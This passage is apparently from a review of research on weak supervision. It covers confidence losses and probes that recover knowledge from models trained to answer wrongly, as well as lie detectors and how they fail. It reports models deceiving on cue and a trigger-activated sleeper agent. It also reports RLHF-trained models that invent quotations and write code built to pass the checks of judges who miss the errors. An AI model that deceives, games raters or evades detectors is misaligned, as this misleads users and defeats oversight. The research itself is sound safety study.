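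### A loss that lets the student keep its answer

The team's most successful remedy on the language tasks was to change the loss. The "auxiliary confidence loss" is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here *f* is the probability that the student gives to "true", *f_w* is the probability that the supervisor gives to it, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The first term is ordinary training on the supervisor's labels. In the second term, *f̂* is the student's current answer rounded to 1 or 0, so this term rewards the student for becoming more confident in that answer. The weight α, which sets the balance between the two terms, starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

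Minimising this sum is the same as training on the blended target (1 − α) · *f_w* + α · *f̂*. Suppose that, for the false 10% claim, the supervisor gives 80% to "true" and the student gives 10%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 80%, so the student would switch to the wrong answer. In the blended target, the student's 10% is rounded to 0, so with α at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2. The student loses some confidence but still answers "false". Even a completely certain supervisor would raise the target only to 0.25.

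With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the new loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases, a student's answers matched the true answers more often than they matched the labels it had trained on.

However, the calculation is the same whether the claim is true or false. If the supervisor had been right and the student wrong, the target would still be 0.2 and the student would keep its mistake. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If the student is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, the second term preserves 70 correct answers and 30 errors. If the student is right in only 40, the term does more harm than good. This fits the finding that the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students.

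The loss could entrench a student's mistakes in several other ways:

- Rounding treats a slight leaning like a firm belief. A student that gives 45% to a true statement gets the same rounded answer as one that gives 3%.
- If a student picks up one of the supervisor's errors early in training, while α is low, the second term then defends that error as the student's own answer.
- When student and supervisor share a misconception, both terms push towards it.
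- The cut-off for rounding moves so that half of each batch counts as "true". This suited the balanced test sets, but if 70% of the statements in a batch are true, the rule rounds at least 20% of the batch to the wrong answer.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore stresses finding out whether the strong model knows an answer before changing the supervision it gets.

### Why a student can correct its teacher

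Theorists have tried to explain how a student can do better than the labels it learns from. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur give a geometric answer in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). They consider tasks with numerical answers, where the error is the average squared difference from the truth. Fine-tuning can turn the student into any of a certain set of functions, and training picks the one closest to the supervisor's labels. The distance that remains is called the misfit. Their main theorem is

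student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

A drawing on graph paper shows why. The truth is a point at the centre of the sheet, and the functions available to the student form the horizontal line through it. The supervisor's labels lie 3 units to the right and 4 up, so their squared distance from the truth is 25. Training moves the student to the point on the line nearest the labels, which is 3 units to the right of the truth. The misfit, or squared distance between the student and the labels, is 4² = 16, and the student's remaining squared error is 3² = 9, which add up to 25. The student has dropped the vertical part of the supervisor's error, which it cannot express, and copied the horizontal part in full.

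The theorem assumes that the student can express the truth, and that any weighted average of two functions the student can express is also one it can express. The second condition holds when training adjusts only a model's last layer, but generally not when it adjusts the whole model. In experiments on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules such as solubility, the gain was almost equal to the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, with an extra error term when the second condition fails.

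A gain therefore depends on the student being unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes. A student flexible enough to fit every label has no misfit, so the theorem does not guarantee any gain. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes that the student repeats the supervisor's errors where they overlap with what the student can represent. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that accuracy is an incomplete guide to choosing a supervisor, because a slightly less accurate one may make errors that the student can filter out.

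*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives two conditions under which a student will correct the weaker model's mistakes. Mislabelled examples must have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text, and the student must usually give neighbours the same answer. A student that repeats a wrong label will then also get many of the correctly labelled neighbours wrong, so its loss will be higher than if it had corrected the label.

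For a student that always treats neighbours alike, their bound within one class of examples is

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here α is the share of wrong labels in the class and is unrelated to the weight in the confidence loss. *c* measures how well connected the correctly labelled and mislabelled examples are. For example, if a sizeable group contains half of the correctly labelled examples, at least a fraction *c*/2 of the mislabelled ones must have a neighbour in it. The last term is negative when *c* exceeds two thirds.

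Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their deliberately crude teacher labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label if the two appeared equally often. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model.

| True class of review | Connection (c) | Teacher's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
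|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones. A student can therefore outperform its teacher overall while repeating nearly all of the teacher's mistakes on one kind of question.

When a wrong label comes from a misconception, the student may have no correct neighbours to learn from. A teacher who believes the 10% claim will mark it true however someone phrases it, so all the closest neighbours of the wrong label are also wrong and *c* is close to zero. If the teacher had mislabelled one version by accident, the labels on the other versions would be correct. More labels from the same teacher would not help. In the setting that *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) studies, training on weak labels does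 not converge on the truth however much data the student gets.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives another reason a student might do better than its teacher. It shows that a student can learn the easy parts of a task from its teacher and fill in the hard parts from its own pretraining. Of the theories, this one seems to fit factual questions best, since there the model mainly needs to learn from the labels what kind of answer to give. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training for too long, a risk that OpenAI's falling accuracy curves had already suggested.

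### From small models to human supervisors

A language model can probably predict human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes, because it learned from human writing. Burns and colleagues give this as one reason that their results may be too optimistic, since their student models had not learned to imitate small models in pretraining. The results with artificial supervisors are therefore a better guide to human misconceptions than the main results.

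The form of the labels also matters. On the language tasks, students trained on the supervisor's probabilities, which were usually well calibrated, so an uncertain supervisor might give a wrong answer a probability of only 55%. That label moves a confident student toward the wrong answer much less than an unqualified "true" from a person who has never doubted the claim.

The OpenAI researchers worried that their tasks were too easy because similar questions and answers had appeared in the pretraining data, which might not be true for superhuman abilities. The correct answers to ordinary factual questions usually do appear in that data, so in this respect the results should carry over better to factual labels than to superhuman abilities. The AlexNet experiment also found gains with image models that had seen no category labels in pretraining.

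The student's gains also depend on how similar it is to its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the experiment with newer open-weight models and found consistently larger gains on tasks where the two models were less similar. People and language models differ in many ways, which may help when people supply the labels, but models have also learned some of people's misconceptions.

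Burns and colleagues suggested testing the analogy by having third-grade children supervise a strong model. Until someone measures performance gap recovered (PGR) with human labels, it seems reasonable to expect models to resist people's careless errors about as well as they resisted randomly flipped labels, but to resist common misconceptions much less well than the headline figures suggest.

### Students that fail where the supervisor can't check

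So far, only the labels have pushed the student toward wrong answers. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) added a second goal. They trained students to identify the less harmful of two chatbot replies, using labels from a weaker model. They also rewarded some students for harmful choices, and trained others at the same time on examples of helpful replies, because being helpful sometimes conflicts with avoiding harm. The labels were about harm rather than facts, but the researchers recorded which answers each model knew.

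The researchers counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on true labels, it gave the right choice at least 75% probability. To calculate what they call the deception score, they took the cases that a student got right without the second goal and wrong with it. The score is the share of these cases in which the student knew the answer and the supervisor did not. Ideally it would be near zero, because a student with conflicting goals should first give up the answers it is unsure of. In the first set of experiments, the scores were around 20% or higher, and some exceeded 50% when the supervisor was the smallest model. The scores rose as the gap between student and supervisor grew.

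A stronger student knows more that its supervisor doesn't, so some of the increase in the score follows from that alone. Yang and colleagues checked this for one supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the share of questions that only the student knew the answer to. They concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

The experiment's results can be explained without deception and without the student working out what the supervisor knows. Where the supervisor doesn't know the answer, its labels are often wrong or close to 50%, so they give the student little incentive to choose the harmless reply, and a competing reward can easily outweigh them. Yang and colleagues also tried training only on labels that were both correct and confident, and the deception scores did not fall. They took this as a sign that students could detect the limits of the supervisor's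 knowledge in some subtler way. But filtering the labels removes nearly all training on the questions the supervisor can't answer, so the student still has little incentive to get them right.

The version without a second goal is closer to the problem of wrong factual labels. Yang and colleagues compared students trained on weak labels with students trained on true ones, and again found that errors shifted towards questions only the student knew as the gap between student and supervisor widened. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish deception from a simpler cause, which is that a stronger student can answer more of the questions that the supervisor labelled wrongly. These detectable label errors seem sufficient to explain the result.

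One countermeasure, having the weak model train a medium-sized model that then trained the strong one, reduced deception scores, though not to zero. Burns and colleagues had tried the same chain of models, which greatly improved their chess results but brought small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

### How the early results have held up

Other groups have reproduced the basic effect. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found consistent gains across 21 language datasets using two open models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. Most of the changes it tried to the training method did not help, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. However, *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and those trained on true ones.

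The effect can disappear on harder tasks. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) trained strong models on weaker models' solutions to mathematics problems. On a set of grade-school problems, students trained on worked solutions scored 75%, while those trained on bare answers scored 14%, which was worse than their supervisors. A student that must answer without working can't calculate step by step, so the result may not extend to facts that a model can recall. But factual labels are usually bare answers too, with no reasoning in which a student could notice a mistake.

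In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far better methods could close the gap. Two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods for predicting which chatbot reply people preferred, and their best PGR was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 0.97 within five days at a cost of about $18,000.

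The agents could submit unlimited attempts, and a scoring system compared each one with the true labels. A developer whose only labels come from the weak supervisor wouldn't have that feedback. The agents also exploited shortcuts, such as choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was often right. Even so, their best method also improved on the human-tuned results in mathematics and coding. Another method also worked in mathematics but failed in coding, because it relied on the strong model's own untrained judgements, which were much poorer there.

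Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method, which used the strong model's own preferences to correct the labels, improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. On this data, those preferences were too weak to help much. The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they asked only for a one-word choice between two replies. Strong models are often much more confident about settled facts than about which of two replies is more helpful, so the method might work better on factual labels.

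## Models trained to give wrong answers on cue

When a strong model's replies don't show what it knows, a researcher can try using a probe to read the right answer from the model's internal activity. To test whether this works, the researcher needs a model that reliably gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues at EleutherAI and the University of Washington built 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They made one for each combination of eight language models and 12 yes-or-no tasks.

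Every prompt contained a name. If the name was Alice, the training label was correct. If it was Bob, the label followed a simple rule that often gives the wrong answer:

- Is this city in the northern hemisphere? Bob's label is "yes" if the city lies east of the Greenwich meridian.
- Did this person write this book? Bob's label is "yes" if the author's first name is right.
- Is this sum correct? Bob's label is "true" only if the first digit is one higher than it should be.

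These errors are systematic, so Bob resembles a supervisor with a misconception more than one who makes careless slips.

### Recovering the right answer

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each building on the results of the one before. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on the activity in a single layer during Alice prompts, then applied it to Bob prompts. On Alice prompts the right answer and the model's reply are the same, so the probe could have learned to detect either one. Its output on Bob prompts would contradict the model's replies if it had learned to detect the right answer, and match them if it had learned to detect the coming reply.

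In the middle layers, probes usually gave the right answer even in Bob prompts. In later layers, some gave Bob's answer instead, as one would expect if the model works out the facts first and turns them into a reply near the end. To choose a layer without looking at Bob prompts, the researchers took the earliest one where the probe's advantage over guessing in Alice prompts was at least 95% of its maximum.

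The researchers scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's. In a harder test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. A developer who can check only easy answers is in a similar position. On these hard questions, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers scored 0.87 in Alice prompts. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

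The results varied widely between tasks. The same kind of probe recovered 92% of the gap on hemispheres but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. On regional capitals and book authors, the models barely learned Bob's errors, so there was almost no gap to recover. Most of the clear evidence therefore comes from arithmetic and judging texts, with less from the kind of fact that a mistaken teacher would mislabel.

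In arithmetic, the probe might also compute the sum itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tested for this with other models. Probes that did the addition themselves should have found the correct result in every layer where they could read the numbers being added. The paper's probes found it reliably only in deeper layers, which suggests that the models had computed it, though the paper does not claim that the probes found a clean representation of the correct answer.

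### An alarm for untruthful answers

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that raises an alarm when a model's internal activity looks unusual. For each prompt, it lists the probe's scores in every layer. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the lists from Alice's easy questions, then measures how far a new list *x* lies from the centre:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average list and Σ describes how the scores vary together. A departure from μ counts for more where Alice's lists hardly vary. The detector needs no examples of untruthful answers, yet it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

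The detector may have been reacting partly to the name "Bob", because the two sets of prompts contain different names. On the three tasks where the name made little difference to the model's answers, the best versions still scored 0.75 to 0.90, well above guessing. The name can't explain the whole result, though, because a detector that reacted only to the name would have scored higher on those tasks. Wrong labels in ordinary training data don't come with a name attached. Mallen and colleagues propose an experiment that would be much closer to that situation, with no sign in the prompt of whether the label is reliable.

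### Half of the training rewards the right answer

The main limit of the design is that Alice's half of the training rewards correct answers to the same kinds of question, so a quirky model has to keep working out the right answer to succeed on Alice prompts. If every label on a subject reflects the same misconception, training doesn't reward a model for retaining the correct information.

In four of the 12 tasks, the main version of the prompt asks whether Alice or Bob "thinks" that something is true. A model that answers "yes" for Bob is correctly describing Bob's opinion, so it has no reason to give up its own view of the facts.

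Training without Alice's correct examples wouldn't necessarily erase the right answer either. A small change to the last step, where the model turns what it knows into a reply, might be enough to match the labels. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) supports this possibility. It fine-tuned models on random labels, with no correct half, and found that probes worked about as well afterwards as before. Random labels don't teach a consistent falsehood, however. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) studied networks that had memorised corrupted labels. Simple probes classified new cases better than the networks themselves, and transferring a probe's weights to a network's last layer immediately gave the network the probe's accuracy.

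*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports the closest test, which used five language models fine-tuned on incorrect answers. Before fine-tuning, the best probes separated honest from dishonest conditions with scores of 0.73 to 0.84. After fine-tuning, the scores were 0.16 to 0.28 higher. According to the paper, the probes may have picked up traces of the fine-tuning itself, so the increase doesn't show that the models had a clearer grasp of the truth.

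The length of training may also matter. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the fast suppression of a behaviour from a slower drift in the representations behind it. Some training does remove the signal. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, an internal measure of falsity fell from 0.534 to 0.013 after a model learned to accept false facts. A short run of fine-tuning on wrong labels probably leaves the right answer readable, but experiments on the quirky models can't show that a longer run would.

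### Wrong examples in the prompt

A model can also pick up wrong labels from its prompt, without any training. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labelled examples followed by a new case to classify. The 14 main tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and sorting texts by topic. In the misleading prompts, the labels were swapped consistently, so every text of one type carried the label of another.

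The researchers then applied the model's own output step to its activity in earlier layers, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. Unlike a probe, this method, known as the logit lens, needs no training, so it can't pick up a pattern from the researcher's labels. These are the average accuracies for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters:

| | Correct examples | Wrong examples |
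|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Stopped after layer 16 | 64.0% | 47.7% |

Up to about layer 13, GPT-J was equally accurate with correct and wrong examples. In later layers, its accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. Halawi and colleagues traced much of the fall to attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. Some heads in the later layers copy the labels of similar earlier examples. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the model's total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by 39% on average and barely changed accuracy with correct examples.

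So a wrong answer can arise late, after the model has partly worked out the right one. But stopping GPT-J early recovered only about 10 of the 28 percentage points it had lost, and two other models in the same comparison gained less than three points. A prompt also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it could not have erased what the model knew. And a model could reasonably take a consistent swap as a new way of using the labels, and follow it without stating anything it believes is false.

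### Facts that models encode but do not state

Models sometimes fail to state facts they encode even when nobody has given them wrong labels. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this by asking how well a model ranks possible answers to a question. They paired every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculated

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

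External scores use only the model's probabilities, such as how likely it is to write an answer or to call it true when asked. Internal scores come from a probe. If the probe ranks answers better than any external method does, the researchers call this hidden knowledge.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. Two of the six answers in the paper's example were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B ranked three pairs correctly by its probability of writing each answer, so K was 0.375. Asking it whether each answer was true raised K to 0.625, and the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

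The full test had about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with seven to nine billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. Internal scores were on average 40% higher than the best external ones. Hidden knowledge varied widely between models, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

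This knowledge is hard to turn into better replies. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

Nobody had trained these models to answer the questions wrongly. So if a probe is more accurate than a model's replies after the model has been trained on wrong labels, some of that gap may have existed before the training. To see what the labels changed, a researcher needs the same comparison from before training. The results also suggest that a developer might be able to find some wrong labels from a model's internal activity, even if the model would never write the right answer.

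### Probes that track something other than truth

A probe can do well on its test questions without detecting anything that represents truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt probes that had seemed to recognise true statements on any subject. A probe trained on subjects such as animals and cities correctly judged 83% of scientific facts. When the researchers negated those facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 41%, worse than chance. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53%.

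Later results partly answer this objection. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes on two newer models separated true from false negated statements perfectly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on factual statements generally also worked on multiple-choice questions and summaries. The failure with negation now looks like a weakness of particular probes and models.

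Levinstein and Herrmann have a second objection, which better training data can't fully remove. Researchers can train a probe only on statements that people can label with confidence. Nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed, so a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" will pass the same tests as one that detects truth. If some of the labels are wrong, as in Dekker's survey, a probe that detects "commonly believed" might even score higher than one that detects truth, for the same reason that a model gains by imitating its supervisor. Including well-checked misconceptions in the probe's training data is a sensible precaution, because they are commonly believed but false.

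*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. Probes transferred between ordinary truth and sycophancy much better in models that had not yet had chat training. This suggests that chat training makes sycophantic lies harder to detect from a model's internal activity. Repeating a supervisor's misconception is a similar kind of falsehood, so it may become harder to detect too.

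### Probes trained without labels

Some researchers hoped to avoid wrong labels altogether by training probes without any. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes a question and adds each possible answer in turn, "yes" and "no", to make a pair of texts. The probe gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

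The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its opposite. The second term discourages the probe from assigning 50% to every claim. The idea was that few things inside a model other than its knowledge would be this consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the question can satisfy the formula equally well. For example, p⁺ could be 1 and p⁻ could be 0 when the question mentions a city, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities would always add up to one and the smaller would always be zero, so the loss would be zero whatever the right answers are.

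The researchers, a team at Google DeepMind, also found this in practice when they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Probes trained without labels could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones, and many had learned to detect which word had been added. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, these probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments.

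Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same problem, because a strong model can represent what other people believe, and those beliefs are consistent too. They disagree with the suggestion that a model may contain so few such sets of beliefs that a researcher could list them and pick out the model's own, since it helps a model to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. A supervisor's misconceptions could be among them.

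Results from the quirky models gave CCS some support. When it worked well on Alice prompts, it rarely switched to Bob's answers later. But it recovered only 54% of the gap in the harder test, and only 15% when its training data included Bob prompts. Training on unlabelled questions was supposed to be the method's advantage, but here it made the results worse.

### Models trained to lie

More recent work has tested probes on models whose training rewarded deception. For *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu trained models to tell an ally a secret digit, 0 or 1, and to tell a rival the other digit. One model gave the rival the wrong digit every time. In its last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, so it ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 in the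 same layer, so the correct digit could still be recovered there. The ally-only probe was also perfect in some earlier layers, which fits the results with Alice and Bob. However, the prompt stated the digit, so the probes may only have been detecting a copy of it.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tested models on facts they had to recall. His probe borrows from a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect one true detail of a crime among several invented ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The probe compares the model's internal activity for each option in a multiple-choice question and picks the one the model seems to recognise as correct. It picked the right option 85% of the time with a model trained to answer MMLU questions wrongly, compared with 30% on questions whose answers the model hadn't learned. When other training had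 removed the knowledge instead of hiding it, the probe did no better than on those unlearned questions, which is good evidence that it wasn't supplying the answers itself.

The result was weaker, at 63%, for a version trained to imitate a weaker model, the case here closest to copying a mistaken supervisor. Both versions had learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a trigger, so their training, like that of the quirky models, favored keeping the right answers. Dingeto adds that a model trained to evade the probe could defeat it.

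Detectors have done much worse when they had to judge whether a model was lying about itself. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something. One kind treated every user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, checked the hidden beliefs in the reasoning that the models wrote before replying, and tested some of them in new situations, such as translations into French where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. They then compared detection on these models with detection on models that a prompt had told to lie. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%:

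| Detector | Prompted to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive statements | 85% | 52% |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

A separate AI judge that could read the models' reasoning scored 82% on the trained models. The score was this high partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs, and had removed replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them.

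These detectors faced a harder test than the probes on the quirky models because they were trained on one kind of lie and tested on another. Mallen and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same task. For checking factual labels, training a probe on questions from the same subject therefore seems better than relying on a general lie detector.

Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of earlier models that researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it automatically. In either case, a detector that finds no lie could be right.

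A model might also give false answers because it is playing a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 of the replies. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the test compared right and wrong answers from the same character. If training on a teacher's labels gets a model to play a mistaken teacher, probes like these could miss its false answers too.

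### Reading out an answer and finding a belief

A probe that always finds the right answer may still not have found what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a man whose uncle gives him stock tips that are always wrong. The nephew can make excellent forecasts from his uncle's information by reversing the tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and buys shares according to his own bad predictions.

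They suggest three conditions, adapted from the philosopher Harding, for calling something inside a model a belief. The candidate must carry information about what is true, the model must use it, and it must be able to be wrong. Accuracy on test questions is evidence only for the first condition. The third is easy to overlook because researchers usually grade probes against the facts. If a model sincerely accepts the 10% claim, a probe that reads its beliefs correctly should classify the claim as true, but this grading would count that as an error.

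Researchers test the second condition by changing the internal activity that a probe reads and checking whether the model's answer changes. Dingeto strengthened the "recognised as correct" signal on a wrong option, and the model then chose that option 19% of the time. Random changes of the same size had this effect only 0.5% of the time. The model therefore uses the signal, but it usually kept its original answer, so other things must also affect its choice. In the quirky models, changes in the middle layers had fairly small effects on the replies, although probes worked best there. The directions that most influenced the replies came from a simpler kind of probe than the one that recovered most of the gap.

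A model can also represent the truth but make little use of it in its answers. *Represented but misread* tested two models on negated statements. Before fine-tuning, probes could read perfectly from both models which statements were true, but one model's answers reflected this only weakly, and the other's tended to rank false statements above true ones. Fine-tuning corrected both models' answers.

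A successful probe is useful to a developer whose labels are wrong, even if what it detects isn't a belief. It shows that the right answer is still in the model, so the developer can compare it with the label or try to train the model to state it. To call the model's wrong answer dishonest, the developer would also need evidence that the model itself treats the right answer as true.

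## Human ratings that reward convincing wrong answers

The quirky models gave wrong answers because researchers wrote those answers into the labels. Most chatbots also learn from human ratings of the answers they give, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A wrong answer usually earns a high rating only if the rater misses the mistake. Training on ratings can therefore make a model more accurate or make its mistakes harder to notice.

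In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which of these happens. They trained two small open models with a standard form of RLHF and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. For each question, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had determined the right answer, and the other option was the wrong answer that got the most votes. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

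During training, an automatic reward replaced the human raters. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote for the better of two replies. For programming, they first observed people checking code. These people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

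The final judges were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
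| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. If we assume it stayed level, we can use the first two columns to estimate how many more wrong answers the raters accepted. An accepted wrong answer counts as both an approval and an error, while a correct answer counts as only one or the other. Half of the combined rise in approvals and errors is therefore the growth in accepted wrong answers, about 11, 8 and 14 percentage points of all answers.

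An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two options is worse than guessing. A developer who used those verdicts as labels for the next round of training would have more wrong labels than right ones.

The time limit must explain part of this, since most people would need about a quarter of an hour just to read the passage, so the judges had to rely on the model's argument. But the task-specific reward model had learned from people who worked without a time limit, and training on it still made wrong answers more convincing. Laziness doesn't explain the result either, since the judges used their full three minutes on both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. The fault lay in the reward, because when the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

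### How the arguments and programs changed

Before RLHF, the reading model often defended its wrong answers badly. It might argue for one option and then switch to the other, or cite irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its mistakes about cause and effect were subtler. It also picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which misled even judges who checked the text.

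Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the later version's evidence was more convincing. One question was about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. The earlier model gave a loose argument that publishers would end up with more money. The later model defended the same wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge accepted it because of the statistics.

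After RLHF, the model's wrong programs were more likely to pass the checks judges usually made. Wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while later ones could pass all three to five tests the judge wrote. In one example, the later program passed every test the judge tried, even though it passed only 27% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier program. The later programs also had fewer of the obvious errors that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so judges relied more on their own tests.

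### Persuasion and assertion against belief

Human ratings can reward a model for arguing more persuasively for whatever answer it reaches. This isn't dishonest, and the model may sincerely believe the answer. Ratings can also reward dishonesty, where the model believes the right answer but gives a different one because raters prefer it.

The reading task offers a rough way to tell whether the model learned to persuade or to state what it believes is false. The wrong option was the most tempting one, so a model could have gained approval by switching to it wherever raters were likely to prefer it. That would have lowered its correctness, but correctness did not fall. The model seems to have kept roughly the same mix of right and wrong answers and learned to argue for them better. The study is therefore good evidence that the model learned to persuade, but gives little evidence that it learned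 to state what it believes is false. The evidence is indirect because switches from right to wrong answers and from wrong to right could cancel out in the totals.

Wen and colleagues did not measure what their models believed, but they tried a probe that had detected bad code almost perfectly in a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing. The RLHF model may not have represented its programs as wrong, or the probe may have learned something specific to the sleeper agent.

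The models improved when training rewarded true correctness, which suggests that they could have learned to avoid some of their mistakes. The improvement doesn't show that they already had the right answer when they wrote the wrong one.

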